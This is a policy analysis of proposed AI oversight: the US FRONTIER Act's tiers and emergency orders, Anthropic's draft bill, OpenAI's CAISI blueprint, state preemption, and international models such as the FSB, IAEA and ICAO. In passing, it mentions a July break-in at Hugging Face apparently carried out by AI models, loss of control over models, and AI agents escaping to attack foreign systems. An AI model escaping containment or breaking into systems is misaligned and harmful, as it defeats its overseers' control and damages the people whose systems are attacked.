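Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The most important one for frontier models is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, eleven other AI bills or parts of bills may have moved faster, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

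The bill would put a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of writing detailed rules. Developers' duties increase with their size:

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Also have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor and register |
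| Very large | Also have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

A large developer must register before building or running a frontier model. Registration differs from a licence because officials can't refuse a company that files the form and pays the fee.

The tiers have two gaps. A start-up that spent billions on research but sold nothing would not count as large, so it would need no safety framework or auditor, however dangerous its model. The under secretary may also raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

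The licensed assessors fix one of the main weaknesses of the White House accord, because they must send each report to the government and the company at the same time. They also examine models that a company uses only internally. But the company still chooses and pays its assessor, and the bill protects assessors from almost all lawsuits if a disaster follows.

Assessors would also apply a surprisingly loose standard, accepting a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an assessor sees a 1% chance that a model will contribute to a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss is $5 billion. Read literally, the standard would allow that model if its expected benefits were worth $6 billion. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the patient who takes a drug usually gets both, while an engineered virus might harm people who never used the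 model.

The bill's rules on incidents are stronger than California's. They would count loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report July's break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that an earlier draft allowed 15 days. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

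The bill also allows a developer to delay publishing its report on a model that it shares confidentially for security reasons, but the developer must send the report to the under secretary before or when it shares the model. Such a law would have given officials a right to Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview by the time Project Glasswing began.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must pass the threshold in California's law of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An order could cover research and internal use as well as sales, and could apply only to certain users or purposes.

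In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order first and make the full finding later. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written reasons, last 90 days, and be renewable only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke one could go to prison.

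This is much better than a private letter with no explanation, but a judge could generally review only a final order. In June, Anthropic's models were under export restrictions for 18 days. Under the bill, the secretary could have imposed a provisional order for that long and lifted it before any court could rule on the evidence.

The secretary would also have to prove less than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Read literally, these definitions would require the secretary to show only that a serious risk exists now, even if no disaster is close. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

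Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this procedure would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That should stop a future president from using export controls for that purpose. But a secretary who gave a different reason, such as the threat from foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June, might be able to avoid the new procedure.

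### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies". The draft sets the same thresholds for harm as the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model.

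Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

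Evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. But they could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. However, Hashim says the draft has better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, as well as ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research.

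After its experience in June, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, because judges can't lose their jobs for ruling against the president. But a judge who first has to learn how to assess a disputed cyber evaluation may need weeks, which is too long if a model is already helping attackers. A better law might let the secretary stop a model immediately, as in the FRONTIER Act, and require a judge to confirm the order within 10 days.

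Anthropic has said it will revise its draft AI safety bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, promised to change the part on state law.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing testing body. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to let it evaluate their most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response.

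This would at least have made Anthropic submit Mythos 5.1 to an American government test in September. A developer would find it embarrassing, and perhaps legally risky, to sell a model that CAISI had publicly called dangerous. But publicity has less effect on a company that is close to bankruptcy or racing a rival.

The blueprint also sets a deadline for CAISI's tests. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would protect companies from delays, but it would also let Congress weaken the tests by cutting CAISI's budget. A fairer rule might allow CAISI one short extension if it explained what it still needed to test.

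OpenAI wrote the blueprint before the July attack on Hugging Face. The blueprint's incident rule covers "deployed models", but at least one of the models that carried out the attack may not have been released, so the rule might not have covered all of it.

### A ban and a new department

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development, and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

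To enforce such a ban, officials would have to show that a system has one of the listed traits, which may be easier than proving that it could soon cause a disaster. But the same trait might be harmless in one model and dangerous in another. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the list would cover existing AI. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which would target one of the biggest dangers with less effect on ordinary products.

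The other three proposals leave the first decision to release a model with its developer:

| Job | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are covered | Computing threshold in the law, with tiers by company size | Frontier models, with no rule-writing by Commerce on what counts as safe | Most capable models, for CAISI tests |
| Getting information | Incident reports, audits and summaries of internal risks | Evaluators' reports | Incident reports, audits and periodic technical assessments |
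| Testing | Licensed private assessors | Registered private evaluators | CAISI and certified private assessors |
| Deciding on release and access | Developer | Developer | Developer, after a CAISI test |
| Stopping a model | Commerce secretary | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | No new power |
| Handling incidents and repairs | Reports to Commerce, but no repair programme | Provisions on containment failures | Incident reports and a separate plan to strengthen defences |
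| Answering for decisions | Written reasons, a hearing, later court review and reports to Congress | Court case before a halt | Developer publishes findings and its response |

### What would happen to state laws?

All three proposals would override state laws on frontier safety, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still protect children from AI or regulate how businesses use it.

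The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. LawAI opposed that draft as written but thought a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The July bill limits the override to transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, but sets no end date. State attorneys general could still receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

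The bill would apparently override state laws as soon as it passed, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework. The biggest might not need a licensed assessor for about 18 months, since officials would first have six months to write the rules. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

Anthropic's draft would go further by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a dangerous model.

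### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute still has no legal power over developers. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in 2023 and again in March 2025 that would create an AI Authority. The authority would mainly coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them, so it would be closer to a technical centre than to a body that could stop a model.

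### Would the leading companies capture it?

In *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, Webster (2026) asks why the companies that create AI want Washington to write their rules, and why their plan benefits the front-runners. The danger is what economists call regulatory capture, in which an agency meant to protect the public comes to serve the industry instead, perhaps because it depends on companies for information or because its staff hope to work for them.

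Regulatory capture can produce rules that are too strict for newcomers. The FRONTIER Act's tiers reduce this danger. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators. A company has to hire a licensed assessor only after it has spent $10 billion on AI, so the assessor's cost is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

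The opposite form, in which weak rules block stronger ones, looks more likely here. A developer subject to several states' laws has to win over several legislatures, but it would only have to win over one federal agency if that agency replaced them. Anthropic's draft would be especially useful to a developer, because it would override state laws without letting the Commerce Department write stricter rules later.

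Supporters of a regulator can reply that developers already make these decisions, so even a partly captured agency might be an improvement. This is true only if the agency doesn't prevent others from acting. Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules is a good protection, since a company would then have to capture many offices instead of one. Congress could also have the government assign the assessors and make officials wait before joining a company they had overseen.

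### Delay and competition with China

The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after it accepts the application, by which time an AI model could be outdated. Nuclear licensing is an even worse example. The NRC authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though weak demand was a major reason.

An AI regulator could be much faster if it had enough people. If six developers each released a model every two months, there would be 36 reviews a year. Three teams working continuously could complete them if each review took 30 days. Small updates could skip the full review unless they changed what the model could do. A new kind of danger that nobody has a test for is a harder problem, because more staff may not be able to develop a test within a month.

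Critics also fear that a regulator would help China overtake the United States. The risk depends on what officials delay. If they delay a release for 30 days, the developer loses sales but can keep using the model to build the next one. If they stop internal use or training, they also slow the developer's research. A general pause would therefore give Chinese developers a much better chance to catch up than a short review before release.

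The comparison is also wrong to assume that Chinese companies face no rules. China has required public generative AI services to register with the authorities since 2023, though its rules largely concern the content those services produce. An American regulator could also protect the country's lead by making developers secure their model weights, because a thief who copied the weights would get years of research at once. These points would matter little if the regulator made companies wait months without learning anything useful.

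### A new agency or a stronger old one?

Expertise is probably the best argument for building on CAISI. It already has experience testing frontier models, while a new department would have to find offices, write hiring rules and recruit from the same small group of experts. OpenAI wants CAISI to get the flexible hiring powers that Congress gave the government's computer-chip programme, and to take on new duties only as it becomes able to do them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law. The bill would also authorise its funding.

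Reorganising government can also be slow. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with staff and duties from 22 agencies, and federal auditors immediately put the merger on their list of high-risk programmes. A Department of Artificial Intelligence might be smaller, but it would face some of the same disputes over staff and authority while models kept improving.

The problem with CAISI is that it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president also controls the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to consult the new under secretary for AI before stopping a model, but could ignore the advice.

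For the next year or two, a stronger CAISI seems the better choice, because a new agency would probably spend much of that time getting started. Congress could let CAISI test models before release, give its director a fixed term, and require it to send its findings to Congress as well as to the commerce secretary. The secretary could still make a bad decision, but would find it harder to hide CAISI's warnings.

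## International bodies

CAISI works for the American government, but the flaws that American models find are in software used worldwide. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a project based in Canada. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl from Sweden. A bank in Milan that runs either program is in as much danger as one in Chicago, but the Italian government can't make Anthropic delay a model or share it.

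### How Europe got access to Mythos

Britain got access to Mythos sooner than most countries outside the United States. The AI Security Institute tested it in April, and British financial institutions had access by early June, according to The Next Web.

The European Commission met with Anthropic four or five times about access to its Mythos model, but the talks stalled. In late May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask in person, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. Within days, Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That week it also offered Mythos to 150 more companies in 15 countries if they met its security requirements, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

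ENISA still had to negotiate terms. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one issue was how much of EU systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used the model. The worry is reasonable because a model that searches a network for weaknesses produces a list of them, and the EU would not want a foreign company to hold that list.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 10 September, more than three months after the company offered it. The American export restrictions that cut off foreign users in June lasted only 18 days, so they can't explain most of the wait. OpenAI had already given the agency access to GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). When ENISA got Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not yet use (Nieuws.nl,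 *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

The EU got access late, and to an older version of the model. ENISA can use the model to look for flaws but, unlike the AI Office, it has no power over Anthropic. The EU could offer access to a huge market and send a delegation to California, but a small country's cybersecurity agency has much less to bargain with.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

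The Financial Stability Board (FSB) deals with financial problems that cross borders. The G20, a group of large economies, created it after the 2008 financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also runs the Bank of England.

The FSB's members meet as a plenary, which approves a yearly work programme. Officials then draft a standard, ask for public comments and publish a final version. The standard isn't binding in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. Officials from other countries may later check who has done so and publish what they find, a process called peer review. The FSB can't fine members that haven't adopted the standard, but the published findings can embarrass them.

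Embarrassment has limited effect on whether countries follow international recommendations. The FSB (2025) reviewed how countries had applied its recommendations on crypto-assets and found "significant gaps and inconsistencies", which let companies take advantage of the weakest rules. Crypto is a useful comparison because a crypto company, like an AI developer, can serve customers worldwide from one country.

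### Bailey's warning to the G20

On 31 August 2026 the FSB published a two-page letter from Bailey to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He wrote that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). His most immediate concern was that frontier models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks.

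Much of the letter was about banks. Bailey wanted them to be able to rebuild important systems from bare metal, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that he also told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

But Bailey also wrote that many countries had no systems for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to Seers of Reuters. He called on governments to take "appropriate steps" "on a global basis" to support safe model release. These steps are outside the FSB's control, and he seems to have left them open. They might include Britain's voluntary testing or the EU's power to ban a model. The FSB (2026) promised only to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

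The ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, that day and the next. The U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) treats AI mostly as a source of growth. It mentions risks to finance and other sectors, and the use of AI to strengthen cyber defences, but not the release of models. China objected to four paragraphs on the world economy, trade imbalances and debt, so it apparently accepted the mild wording on AI. Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, writes that the American hosts had tried to keep the meeting to uncontroversial subjects.

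In October the FSB sent the G20 its twelve final "sound practices" for AI, which it had been working on before the letter. Financial firms "should consider" them, according to Hodge (2026), in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*. They may help a bank use AI more safely, but they don't cover when a developer should release a model. The safe use of AI in finance will stay on the FSB's agenda next year (Basar, 2026, in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

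The G20's leaders could still take up Bailey's request when they meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Local experts think AI may be a major topic there (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). But in July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that the United States had hollowed out the agenda.

### An FSB for AI?

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Such a body could start quickly because it would need no treaty. G20 leaders agreed to create the FSB in April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers failed.

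One of the FSB's more effective tools is its yearly worldwide list of systemically important banks, which national regulators require to hold extra capital. An AI board could also list the developers that need the closest scrutiny, and each member could apply its strictest rules to them. Small countries would then not have to assess every developer themselves.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) relies on members with power at home. When they agree on a standard for banks, each can go back to a regulator that can impose it. In an equivalent body for AI, however, the British member might come from an institute that can't make a developer do anything, and the American one from a testing centre in the same position. They could agree on an excellent standard and have no way to apply it. National laws would have to come first, or at least at the same time.

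International rules can take effect very slowly, even with strong national regulators. Regulators agreed the last parts of Basel III, a set of international rules on bank capital, in December 2017. Almost nine years later, ministers at Asheville were still updating each other on putting them into effect.

### Nuclear inspectors

In June, Lagarde drew a comparison with the Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons, which go much further than the FSB. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check.

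The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. If a plant has received 500 kg of plutonium and shipped out 440 kg, it should have 60 kg left. If inspectors find only 50 kg, 10 kg is missing. The agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so this would be an emergency. Inspectors also use seals, cameras and samples of dust to detect work that a country hasn't declared.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explores how institutions similar to those for nuclear technology could use control over computing power to oversee AI. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. Inspectors could count advanced chips, visit the data centres that hold them and compare the developer's training records with its electricity use.

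The comparison with nuclear inspection is limited because the same chip can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and it looks the same doing either. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which companies regard as their most valuable secret. An inspector who examined the training code might learn how to build the model, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh fuel without learning how to build a bomb.

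Bookkeeping also can't detect the theft of a finished model, because copying the weights leaves the originals in place, whereas stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the store. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall much from year to year. A limit on chips that worked this year might therefore miss an equally dangerous model in 2028.

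An AI treaty would also be harder to agree on politically. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and doesn't require them to accept full inspections. An AI version would have to start with those two countries, since they have most of the leading developers, so they would have to accept more inspection than they did for nuclear weapons.

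A country can leave a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any action by the Council. Inspections are still useful without enforcement because they give other countries a warning. For AI, though, the warning might come only weeks before a dangerous model was ready.

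### Rules for aircraft

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, writes minimum standards, and each country certifies its own aircraft and airlines. Other countries must generally accept those certificates if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. ICAO audits the national authorities to see whether they are doing their job.

Audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) matter because other countries act on them. In 2015, ICAO publicly flagged serious safety concerns about Thailand's aviation authority, and Japan and South Korea then blocked new flights by Thai airlines. This gave Thailand a strong reason to fix the problem, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

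Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries, and those countries would regulate their developers. Members would refuse AI products from a country that failed certification. For frontier models, auditors might check whether the national regulator had tested the models before release, checked the security of their weights and received reports of accidents. Governments might accept this more easily than an IAEA for AI because it avoids sending foreign inspectors into companies.

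The United States would probably fail such an audit today, since no American agency has a general duty to check frontier models. Other countries would then have to decide whether to refuse the best models in the world. Refusing models from OpenAI and Anthropic would hurt a country's own defenders, whereas refusing a Thai airline only inconveniences travellers.

Certifying AI models under standards from a body like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) might not keep countries safe. A country can turn away an aircraft because it has to land there to do business, but it can't turn away a criminal who uses a model from abroad. Certification is also easier for aircraft because a design stays much the same for years. ICAO typically takes about two years to adopt a standard, and in that time an AI developer may replace its best model several times.

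Aviation's rules on accidents would be easier to copy. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the plane was designed and built may take part. The aim is to prevent future crashes, and courts deal with blame separately. If an American company's AI agents broke into a French company's computer systems, a similar rule would let French investigators see the agents' records without waiting for the developer to volunteer them, though it would still require an American law to make the developer hand them over.

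### The institutes and the UN panel

In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that refers to research but not to enforcement.

Members have run joint tests to see whether institutes in different countries get the same results from the same model. If a model breaks into a computer network in a test in London but fails the same test in Singapore, the institutes may have used different tools or allowed a different number of attempts, and officials need to know that before they rely on either result. The institutes have also tested AI agents in several languages, since a safeguard that works in English may not work in another language.

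The network's first joint exercise tested a version of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could download. Sharing tests of unreleased models is harder. A developer that lets the British institute examine a model hasn't agreed to let the Kenyan one examine it too, and the unpublished American framework might not allow such sharing. The network therefore can't do much for a country that has no access of its own.

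Smaller groups can share more because their members already trust each other. This year the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint statement on frontier AI that recommended basic cyber risk management. Nayyar (2026), in *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*, welcomes the advice but thinks organisations need to do more.

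The UN has a much wider membership but less access to models. In August 2025 its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years. They summarise existing research in an annual report, and their mandate excludes military uses. They can't demand access to models or confidential test results. An annual report is also slow for this subject, since models' hacking skills improved so much between April and November.

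The panel can still be useful to governments that have no testers of their own. A minister in Ghana or Peru may trust a report by scientists from many countries more than a report by Anthropic or the White House.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September that his government rejected attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". The government does belong to the institute network and signed the Five Eyes statement, but it prefers to work with partners it chooses. Most of the companies that other countries want to oversee are American.

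China voted for the panel and generally wants the UN to play a central role. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Both positions serve its interests, because a UN process would give China a say over a technology that American companies lead, and an organisation in Shanghai would give it more influence. Despite China's support for global rules, its developers have published the weights of powerful models.

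Neither government seems to have offered to let foreign inspectors examine its developers. A direct agreement between the two could therefore achieve more than a statement by all the G20's members. They might start with something small, such as a promise to warn each other when an AI agent escapes and attacks systems abroad. Both would benefit even if they trusted each other very little, because a warning could keep an accident from looking like a deliberate attack.

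### What countries can do together

International bodies can do part of most of the seven oversight jobs, but developers have to obey them only if national or EU law requires it.

| Job | What an international body can do | What needs national or EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are covered | Agree on a common threshold or list | Making it binding |
| Getting information | Share reports in a common format | Making developers report |
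| Testing | Develop methods and compare results | A right to examine the model |
| Deciding on release and access | Recommend which foreign defenders should get early access | The decision itself |
| Stopping a model | Warn other countries and coordinate orders | The order to the developer |
| Handling incidents and repairs | Pass on warnings, run joint investigations and organise repairs | Duties to report, keep records and fix flaws |
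| Answering for decisions | Peer review | Courts and legislatures |

Repairing software flaws is the most promising of these, because countries already cooperate on it and every user of a program benefits from a fix. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each publicly known flaw a number, so a maintainer in Sweden and a hospital in Brazil can be sure they mean the same one. The programme depends on American government money, and in April 2025 its contract was within a day of expiring when CISA extended it. Other governments could share that cost, and pay more people to check reports and write patches, without waiting for the United States and China to agree on who may stop a model.
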